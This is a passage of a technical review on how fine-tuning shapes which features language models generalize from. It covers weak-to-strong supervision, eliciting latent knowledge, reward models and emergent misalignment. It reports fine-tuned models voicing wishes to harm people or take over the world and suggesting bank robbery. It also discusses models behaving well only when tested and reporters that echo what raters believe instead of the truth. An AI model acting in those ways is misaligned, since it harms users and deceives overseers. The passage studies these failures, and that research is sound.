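These results concern the amount of training data and come from models that are tiny by current standards. They don't fully isolate the effect of data, because the researchers searched for the best model size separately for each amount of text, and RoBERTa-base also had text from more sources. The shift could well be complete at the sizes that later studies covered. That would reconcile it with the stable ranking of 37 features, which researchers measured only in models with at least 1.7 billion parameters and far more training text.

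### Fine-tuning on 16 examples

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, so parameter count varied on its own. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. The surface cue was the words the two sentences share, which had misled BERT about the lawyer and the judge. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples from one of two ordinary datasets, RTE and MNLI, and then tested it on HANS, a challenge set in which the cue is often wrong.

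Each run used only 16 training examples, and the researchers repeated it with ten different sets of examples. The table shows how much higher each model's average accuracy on the challenge set was than that of the smallest model, in percentage points:

| Parameters | Trained on RTE | Trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 10 |
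| 13 billion | 14 | 11 |
| 30 billion | 9 | 7 |

Most of the improvement came between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the largest model did slightly worse than the two next largest. More training examples widened the difference between model sizes. With up to 128 examples, the larger models improved on both the ordinary task and the challenge set, while the smallest improved only on the ordinary task.

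The result depends on when training stops. For the table, the researchers kept the version of each model that did best on the ordinary task. When they instead kept the version that did best on the challenge set, smaller models also generalized well. After training on RTE, for example, seven of the ten runs with the 2.7-billion-parameter model did at least as well on the challenge set as on the ordinary one. The smaller models had therefore relied less on the cue at some point in training, but scores on ordinary test examples could not be used to tell when. Choosing a version by its score on the challenge set also uses conflict cases, and about 50 were enough in a test with the 13-billion-parameter model.

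Accuracy on the challenge set also depends on both which feature a model follows and how well it can judge implication. A small model that relied on implication but judged it badly would score about the same as one that relied on shared words. A third dataset, on whether two questions mean the same thing, can't resolve this ambiguity. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer, so few of them had learned even the ordinary task.

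### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a harder case than an ambiguous training set: the intended feature predicts the labels less well than its rival does. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for people they used small models, in three steps:

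1. They fine-tuned a small model, the *weak supervisor*, on correct labels, and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the *strong student*, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the *strong ceiling*, the best result one could expect from the student.

The unintended feature is "what the supervisor would answer", which fits every training label. The truth fits only as many of them as the supervisor got right. A student that learned exactly what its labels specify would be no better than its supervisor. The *performance gap recovered* measures how far the student gets beyond that:

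PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
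|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No clear gain |

The most direct evidence about feature choice comes from the conflict cases, the test questions that the supervisor got wrong. Larger students agreed with the supervisor on these questions less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn its mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer is right. Part of the trend toward disagreement must reflect ability, because a student can reliably correct only the mistakes it can detect. Every student still copied some errors, since students agreed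 with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right.

### Is the task already prominent in the student?

Burns and colleagues conjectured that training a strong model on weak labels works when the intended task is already "salient" to the strong model, because the labels then only have to elicit the task, not teach it. They had three kinds of evidence for this.

The first was prompting. On seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on many examples, while smaller models did poorly.

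The second was an attempt to make a task more prominent without revealing the correct labels. Before training the students to predict which replies people prefer, the researchers trained them to predict the text of the conversations, including replies people had disliked. This helped the students recover about 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap, even measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. Because the researchers changed the student and kept the supervisor's labels the same, this is better evidence for the conjecture than a correlation between models would be. But the extra training may also have taught the students something new, since people or stronger models could have written some of the replies.

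Finally, they trained linear probes on the final activations, with these results averaged over a set of language tasks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, even though training had rewarded the student for repeating mistakes. The probes also suggest that these tasks were only partly linearly accessible before fine-tuning, though probes at an earlier layer might have done better.

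The prominence of a task can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for why the chess result gets worse with a larger student. Burns and colleagues got better results on chess by training in several small steps, where the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then trains a larger one. This helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting preferences.

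A different remedy adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The research group EleutherAI later tried several methods for improving on plain fine-tuning, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of a consistent gain.

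### Truth first, mistakes later

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen all the training examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 points to the gap recovered. The researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct labels, which a real developer would not have.

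The two-feature model of fine-tuning gives a reason for this order. Let u now be the truth and v the supervisor's answer, with a and b still setting how prominent each is in the student. In the earlier version the labels followed u, but now they follow v, so the equations become

dα/dt = a²(ρ − α − ρβ)

dβ/dt = b²(1 − β − ρα)

A supervisor that is right 80% of the time on balanced questions gives a correlation ρ of 0.6. Suppose the truth is much more prominent in the student than the supervisor's answer is, so that a is much larger than b. Then α quickly rises to about 0.6 while β grows slowly from zero. On the supervisor's mistakes, the student gives the true answer as long as α is greater than β, which lasts until t is about 0.73/b². With unlimited training, α falls back to 0, β reaches 1, and the student copies every mistake.

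Halving b makes the good phase four times as long. In a fixed amount of training, a larger student would therefore copy fewer mistakes if the small model's systematic errors were less prominent in the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses error bounds to reach the same advice, which is to avoid training the strong model for too long on weak labels.

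### Predicting the gap from representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out which mistakes a student copies. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed activations, and assume that only the most prominent directions in the activations carry over from training texts to new ones. For *n* training texts with correct labels *y*, they compare the student with a copy of itself trained on correct labels. The average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new texts is approximately

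gap ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

P_w keeps the part of the labels that the weak model can express with its prominent directions. I − P_w gives the remainder, which is the weak model's error. P_s then keeps the part of that error that the strong model can express with its own prominent directions. The student copies only this part of the error.

In one example, the correct answer is a random number *y* with variance 1. The weak model can read only a mixture of *y* and an irrelevant quantity *z*. Its best predictions are 0.6*y* + 0.49*z*, with a mean squared error of 0.4. The strong model represents *y* clearly but has no prominent direction for *z*. After training on the weak model's predictions, it answers 0.6*y* on new inputs. It has copied the weak model's tendency to underestimate *y* but not the influence of *z*, so its error is 0.16.

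The student in this example fits its training labels almost perfectly, *z* included. It uses many faint directions that are different for every text, so what it has memorized doesn't affect its answers to new inputs. The OpenAI students must have learned at least some of the mistakes in a form that generalizes, because their accuracy on new inputs fell as training went on.

The formula implies that if the strong model represented *z* as prominently as *y*, it would copy the whole error and end at 0.4, no better than its supervisor. A richer representation helps a student only if the extra features don't also explain its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn of the same problem. Their students were unlikely to represent a small language model's errors well, but future models trained on human text will probably represent human errors very well. Success at ignoring a small model's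 mistakes may therefore overstate how well a model would ignore human ones.

Xue and colleagues turned the formula into a score, the size of P_s(I − P_w), that can be computed without correct labels. It correlated strongly with the student's error in three sets of experiments. In one of them, 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B, and the researchers fine-tuned the whole student, which the theory doesn't cover. Among the weak models with smaller activations, the score tracked the student's error even though the size of the weak model hardly did. The theory explains why some supervisors are better than others. But each experiment used a single strong model and varied only the supervisor, so none tested whether a larger student copies fewer mistakes.

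### Accidental correlations at 405 billion parameters

Developers usually assemble fine-tuning data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that happen to distinguish one collection from the others and so come to trigger its behaviour. They mainly studied Tülu 3, a set of chat models whose developers published all the training data.

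Tülu 3's training data includes a collection of examples that teach the model to reject false premises. About 250 of them have the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the correct reply is that Watt did not. A model can get these right either by recognizing that the claim is false or by rejecting every question about when somebody invented something. Tülu 3 partly learned the second rule. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replied that he did not invent it. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model with fewer of these examples, or added questions about real inventions with correct answers, it rejected fewer true claims and still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

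To test the effect of size, they compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same fine-tuning examples. They measured how much more often each model showed a behaviour when the prompt contained the trigger, for three correlations in the data:

- Questions in Malay or Indonesian tend to get very short answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" tends to get code without any introduction.
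- Mathematics problems with a character's backstory tend to get one particular format of solution.

All three models had clearly learned all three correlations. The smallest model followed them most consistently, but the researchers saw no other obvious pattern and concluded that scale does not make much difference.

This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it first appears. The prediction concerns cases where an intended feature and a surface cue could each explain the same labels. The training data contain no abstract feature that explains the short answers in Malay as well as the language of the question does. Because that language predicts the length of the reply, any model that learns its training data accurately will pick this up. The invention questions do allow both kinds of explanation, but Murray and colleagues did not include them in the comparison of model sizes.

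Models from the leading companies made similar mistakes. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers also built a tool that searches for prompts that trigger a given behaviour where it doesn't belong. When it searched for prompts that make a model contradict the user without good reason, 52% of its final prompts worked on Haiku 4.5, 39% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5, and 9% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. For unnecessary code, however, the figures were 28%, 15% and 32%. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes or training data of these models, so the comparison can show only that more capable models sometimes share the problem.

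### New facts that larger models memorize

People who hear that robins have a certain kind of bone expect sparrows to have it too, but not whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models also generalize new facts along categories. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a family tree with three levels of branching. The closest relatives share six properties and the most distant share two. All the names and properties are made-up words, as in "bisder chubbles bragely", and no text mentions the categories.

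The researchers continued pretraining existing models and mixed sentences about these entities into the ordinary text. One entity also had a property of its own, the test property, which never appeared with its closest relative, the target. Each of the six more distant entities had its own control property. The *induction advantage* is the log-probability of the test property minus the average log-probability of the six control properties, all measured for the target. It is positive if the model extends facts to close relatives more readily than to distant ones.

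The models learned to generalize in this way. When the researchers removed the shared properties, which were the only evidence for the categories, the advantage disappeared. The advantage was smaller in larger models, both in Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). Larger Pythia models also memorized the stated facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that small models have to rely on the categories because they can't store every fact separately soon enough, while large models don't need the categories.

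More pretraining had the opposite effect. The advantage generally grew when the researchers started from later checkpoints of the same model. As in RoBERTa, training on more ordinary text made a model more likely to use abstract structure, while adding parameters did not.

The result has several limits. All models were trained on the same amount of new text, whereas developers usually give larger models more data. Each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, so learning rate may have varied with size. A smaller advantage also isn't clearly a mistake, because the training text doesn't state that the target has the test property, and a model can interpret the text correctly without inferring it. The experiment measures how readily models generalize, and developers want such generalization only in some cases.

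### When scale favours the intended feature

A few counterexamples in the training data can matter as much as a large increase in scale. In the grammar experiments, a model trained on 100 million words needed 30 to 100 conflict cases in a training set of 10,000 sentences, and a model trained on a billion words needed 10 to 30. Ten times as much pretraining text reduced the number needed by at most 90. In Tülu 3, adding ordinary questions about real inventions weakened a correlation directly, while a 50-fold increase in parameters did not remove the three tested correlations.

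The amount of training also complicates comparisons between sizes. Larger models usually learn faster, so they are further along after the same number of steps. If every model first learns the general feature and then the exceptions, a large model could look worse at a fixed step simply because it reached the second stage sooner. In the taxonomy experiment, the advantage was already smaller in larger models over the first 1,000 steps, but they were also memorizing faster by then. Comparing models at the same level of memorization would be more informative.

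Memorizing was unusually easy in that experiment because the eight entities and their properties amount to 55 facts, and every batch contained all of them for 5,000 steps. A weak supervisor's mistakes are harder to memorize in a useful form because they are scattered over thousands of texts and follow no simple rule that the student already represents. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

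Models sometimes generalize even when they could easily memorize the training examples. Each OPT model saw the same 16 examples 40 times and could have memorized their labels, yet the larger models often generalized well. This is probably because they could already judge, to some extent, whether one sentence implies another, so fine-tuning only had to connect this judgement to the answers "yes" and "no". The invented categories, by contrast, didn't exist in any model before it was trained on the new facts. When Sobotka and colleagues grouped the entities by the similarity of their activations, the family tree appeared only after this training.

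This suggests that scale helps most when fine-tuning elicits a feature the model already has, and may not help when the model has to build the feature from data it could memorize instead. The comparison of 37 features fits this reading. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and a newer one with 27 billion could both represent harmfulness before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning relied on it more in the larger model.

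Another result from the taxonomy experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers first trained models on the shared properties alone, so that the models learned the categories before any test property appeared. They then introduced the test and control properties in the prompt, and after a few repetitions the models extended the test property to the closest relative more than to the others. They ran this version on only two models, each with about 1 billion parameters. Repeating it across sizes would show whether larger models generalize more once they have already learned the categories.

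## Misgeneralization when the unintended feature is abstract

Scale seems to help most when fine-tuning elicits a feature that the model already represents, but the model may already represent the unintended feature too. A model that predicts human text has to represent what people believe, what they approve of and what kind of character is speaking, and larger models probably represent all of these better. If one of these features fits the training labels as well as the intended feature does, scale alone does not favor the intended one.

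Another such feature is whether the model is being tested. Developers can only reward behaviour they observe, so "behave well" and "behave well during tests" earn the same rewards throughout training. A conflict case, where the two rules lead to different behaviour, would be a situation that the model takes for ordinary use while a developer is watching. Such cases get harder to build as the signs of a test become easier to read from the model's activations.

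### Two ways to answer the same questions

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a fake image in front of the camera. The predicted footage then looks fine, although the predictor must represent the theft in some form to get the footage right. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence.

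Two very different reporters do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the footage would conclude. They disagree only when the footage is misleading:

| Situation | Footage | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
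|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft behind a fake image | Diamond | No | Yes |

The last row is a conflict case. Nobody can add it to the training data, because a person labelling it from the footage would give the same answer as the simulator. If raters make any mistakes in training, the simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

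Suppose raters mislabel 2% of 10,000 yes-or-no examples, and their mistakes look random to the translator. Correcting the translator's answers to match the labels adds about 0.14 bits per label to the codelength, or 1,400 bits in total. A learner that seeks the shortest description of the labels will therefore prefer the simulator unless it takes at least 1,400 more bits to specify than the translator. With a million labels and the same error rate, the threshold rises to 141,000 bits, so more data of this kind favours the simulator. Gradient descent doesn't search for the shortest description, but relative codelength did predict which features small models picked up in fine-tuning.

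### Why better representations need not favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for a way to make training favor the translator even when both reporters fit every label. One idea is to penalize complexity, because the simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator only has to locate a few concepts. But as the predictor grows, the translator may become more complex, while the simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on the human model. For example, counting the people in a room is simple if the predictor represents the room as a set of solid objects, but takes a much more elaborate function if it represents the room as atoms or fields. Once the predictor is large enough, the simulator could be the simpler of the two.

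Penalizing computation looked more promising to them. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and the computation this saves may grow as the predictor does. The approach fails if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer with little computation, though a well-chosen dataset might prevent that.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's computation, because the predictor produces its predicted footage at the end. In the report's counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has happened, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalized for using late steps could learn to say "safe" at that point.

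These worst-case arguments show that a training method could fail on some possible model, not that it fails on real ones. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. The problem has proved hard to solve. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, explains that some of the submitted proposals can't distinguish a disguised human simulator from a direct translator. Friedl (2026) has since formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, which map how variables and an agent's decisions affect one another.

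Probing results so far are evidence against the worst case, in which reading the truth from a model becomes more complicated as the model grows. Wu and Wei found that probes need fewer labels in larger models. But they tested statements that people can look up, and a probe that read "what well-informed people believe" would score as well on these as one that read the truth. The argument about the vault concerns facts that nobody can check, so no labelled test set exists for them.

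### The case that intended concepts are natural

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* gives a reason for optimism based on *natural abstractions*, which are summaries that keep the information about a thing that matters far away from it and drop the rest. "Tree" is a natural abstraction because whether something is a tree affects a distant observer, but the exact position of every molecule in it has no noticeable effect. Networks trained only to predict their data often represent trees in a simple way, such as one direction in the activations. Wentworth's explanation is that networks lack the capacity to track every detail, so they have to use summaries, and the same summaries are useful to many kinds of learner.

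Human values may be natural in the same sense. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of them. A model fine-tuned on flawed human feedback could then do well by using this existing representation and never learn the details of how people produced the feedback. Wentworth put the chance of this at 10% to 20% if the simple representation exists, so the chance of both is about 10%.

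The estimate is low because the feedback must be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to work out the process behind it. Wentworth says that there may be no range of noise levels that meets both conditions. The codelength example suggests that any such range also narrows with more data, because every additional label makes it more worthwhile to model the raters' mistakes.

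*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis that very different minds would converge on the same concepts. Critics also point out that concepts depend on experience. People who had never seen snow would probably have no word for it, and distant cultures' values may differ too much to form a single concept.

Even if the hypothesis is right, truth may not become more prominent than rater approval. What a rater will approve of is also a useful summary, and for a model that predicts human writing, it may be more useful than the truth. The natural-concepts argument is a good reason to expect truth to become highly accessible in absolute terms, but it also applies to approval.

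### Reward models across 69 shifts

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested how well training on easily checked examples generalizes. They used *reward models*, which judge which of two responses is better. Developers often use these in place of human raters when training other models. The researchers trained a reward model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another, repeating this for 69 such shifts. *Extreme* shifts change the subject, difficulty or language. In *probing* shifts, a suspected unintended feature conflicts with following the instruction.

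High accuracy on the extreme shifts may not mean that a model has learned to recognize when a response follows an instruction. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, trained to judge answers to Python programming problems, was 84% accurate on questions about US history. But on the probing shifts, a model trained on ordinary instructions preferred openly disobedient responses if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also preferred correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones, and answers that repeat common human misconceptions.

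Clymer and colleagues concluded that the reward models had learned to favour a persona like those found in internet text. They compared the fine-tuned model with a rule that picks the response to which the pretrained model assigns higher probability. The fine-tuned model's choice matched the rule's on 70% of test examples and the correct answer on only 66%.

Lack of ability doesn't explain the failures, because the models did almost perfectly on most of the test sets after training on similar examples. The models also didn't simply learn from the training data that probable responses are better. If they had, they should have followed that rule most closely after training on data where it worked well, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest, on what they call weak evidence, that features common in pretraining text are more prominent and so easier to pick up. This would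 fit the finding that frequent features take up more of a model's activations.

They also compared models with 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones, and their mistakes matched those of the probability rule more often. We would expect this if larger models represent both the intended feature and the persona better. Only the probing shifts distinguish the two. They usually agree on the extreme shifts, so a better representation of either one raises accuracy there.

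The researchers kept 15 difficult and varied shifts for the GENIES benchmark. The best method they tested on these used the difference in activations between good and bad responses, as a mass-mean probe does. Relative to the accuracy each model could reach, this method improved on the probability rule by 12% out of a possible 48%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The best method was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. All the models are from 2023 and span only a tenfold range in size, so the flat trend on the probing shifts may not hold for current models.

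### Emergent misalignment

The best-measured example of an abstract unintended feature is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. On unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, while a copy fine-tuned on secure code did not. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

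The insecure-code training set is ambiguous. Every example is consistent with both "write insecure code" and "do harm", and none shows the model being helpful about anything else. Harm is also an abstract feature here, since a vulnerable program shares no vocabulary with a threat of violence.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traces the effect to a persona. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in several narrow fields. One version, trained on bad car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to get money quickly. To find out what had changed, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits activations into many directions, only a few of which are active for any one text. They trained it on GPT-4o's base model because they assumed the important features had formed in pretraining.

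One direction became much more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers than on right ones. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this direction to the original model's activations produced harmful answers, although some were incoherent. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misbehaviour, almost completely for the model trained on insecure code and less for one trained on bad legal information. Further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0%.

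On this account, fine-tuning elicits a persona the model learned from its pretraining text. The steering experiments show that the model uses the persona direction, but not that fine-tuning selected that persona because it was already prominent. Testing that would require comparing models in which the persona's prominence differs.

### Does the effect grow with size?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest comparison of model sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code. Each model then completed 240 openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10, 10 being the most aligned, and the researchers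 subtracted each model's average score after insecure-code training from its average after secure-code training.

The table gives this difference for ten of the open models in two training runs. An asterisk marks runs in which the insecure model was significantly worse.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
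| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the difference in scores was 0.67. GPT-4o, which the researchers counted as having 200 billion parameters based on an outside estimate, had a difference of 2.38. The only two open models that showed the effect in both runs each have more than 200 billion parameters.

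Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that they tested too few models to establish a trend. The correlation depends mostly on the largest models, which also differ from the rest in family and training. Models of equal size differed a great deal, with the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 about twice as badly affected as its base version. The parameter counts also include the inactive parameters of mixture-of-experts models.

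A second experiment used reckless medical advice in place of insecure code. The correlation with size rose to 0.90 across 12 models, but this figure is hard to interpret because the test includes openings about human safety and welfare. Models that learned the medical task well would score badly on these even if nothing had spread beyond that task. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, is a better measure of spread. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful on it, and the correlation with size was 0.72.

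Schreiber and Goldstein also summarize two earlier studies of smaller models. Dickson and colleagues found no significant trend in misalignment from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models were, if anything, slightly less misaligned. However, their test had only about a 49% chance of detecting a real effect. Chua and colleagues found that after training on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B between 0% and 9%. Yet training on insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B. Because the same model can be highly susceptible to one dataset and unaffected by another, there is no single size at which emergent misalignment begins.

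### Overtraining as a confound

Some of the apparent effect of size could come from training large models for too long. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on code for about 40 steps and saved it every five steps. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average before the misalignment became significant. In five of the seven, stopping early would have avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate versions, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

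Every model trained on the same number of examples, so if larger models master the task sooner, they spend more of their training past that point. The last step without significant misalignment was step 8 in both runs for DeepSeek-V3.1, steps 24 and 12 for Qwen3-235B, step 28 for Llama-3.1-70B and step 32 for Qwen3-30B-Base. This order is consistent with larger models being further along at any given step. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is an exception, since its last such step was 36 even though it has 671 billion parameters. Comparing models at equal progress on the task would help separate the effect of size from that of overtraining.

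Early stopping may also be less safe than these figures suggest. The researchers worked back from the end of training to the latest version without a statistically significant difference, but that version could have passed by luck. The underlying feature may also strengthen long before behaviour changes. For example, if a model's log-odds of giving a harmful answer start at −8 nats and rise by 0.2 nats per step, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.03% at the start, 1.8% at step 20 and 50% at step 40. Behaviour seems to change late, even though the log-odds rise steadily from the first step.

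Models trained on bad medical advice showed no such gap. Misalignment appeared after they had learned 39% of the task on average, and stopping early enough to avoid it always meant giving up more than a tenth of the task. Two runs with insecure code were similar, with truthfulness falling from early in training. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that these models learned something general, such as "be deceptive", and wrote insecure code as a result.

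*Model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour, may be unusual in another way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including six with emergent misalignment. The researchers compared each model's activations on the first few tokens of random web text before and after fine-tuning. From the average difference, they could tell what the fine-tuning had been about. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke, the model brought up high-growth stocks.

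The paper attributes this to overfitting to what all the training examples have in common. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. Developers usually fine-tune on much more varied data, so a single theme may spread less in practice than it did in these models.

### Distance from the training data

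In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account. They argue that harm spreads from the training data to whatever the base model represents as similar. To test this, they took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each prompt and the average training prompt in the base model's activations. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

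Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation for the base models was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply more dangerous to begin with. These figures overstate how close the relationship is for a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the scatter, and reported the best layer for each model. In every dataset except insecure code, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful.

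They next compared fine-tuning with two ways of making the original model act badly through its prompt, averaging the results over four models:

| Source of the harmful behaviour | Correlation of harm with distance | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 28 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | 50 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | 0.43 | 17 |

The fine-tuned models misbehaved mainly on subjects similar to their training data. A model that had fully adopted an evil character should misbehave on any subject, as the model instructed to be evil roughly did.

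The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the substance the same. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code format. They then looked for a general misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised that rate to 15.3%.

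This is good evidence against one universal direction for misalignment, but weaker evidence against personas, because a model could represent a villainous character and express it only in contexts that resemble the training data. Harm would then still fall with distance from that data. OpenAI's direction also comes from GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues studied models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a prompt considerably changed how harmful the answers were, and their distance measure did not predict these changes.

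Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues explain the spread mathematically in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. In the two-dimensional model, Spanish code is at (5, 2), Spanish prose at (4, 0) and English code at (1, 2). If fine-tuning on a single passage of Spanish code has to raise a linear output by 1, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of that passage's activations, changing them by (5, 2)/29, because 5² + 2² = 29. The output then rises by 20/29, or 0.69, for Spanish prose and by 9/29, or 0.31, for English code. With a lower learning rate, gradient descent takes more steps but reaches the same result.

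For larger models, Awasthi and colleagues proved that when fine-tuning stays in the lazy regime,

spillover ≥ c × γ² × (average squared change on the fine-tuning examples)

Here spillover is the average squared change in the model's outputs on other texts, and c depends on how smoothly the outputs vary with the weights. The *overlap*, γ, measures how much those outputs must change when the weights move in any direction the fine-tuning examples can push them. Unless the overlap is close to zero, fitting the examples must change the model's outputs on other texts, even if the weights barely move. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, and the researchers tested it only on linear and simple nonlinear models.

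In those tests, the distance between raw inputs did not predict spillover. That doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who measured distance between activations. If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, the activations determine the overlap.

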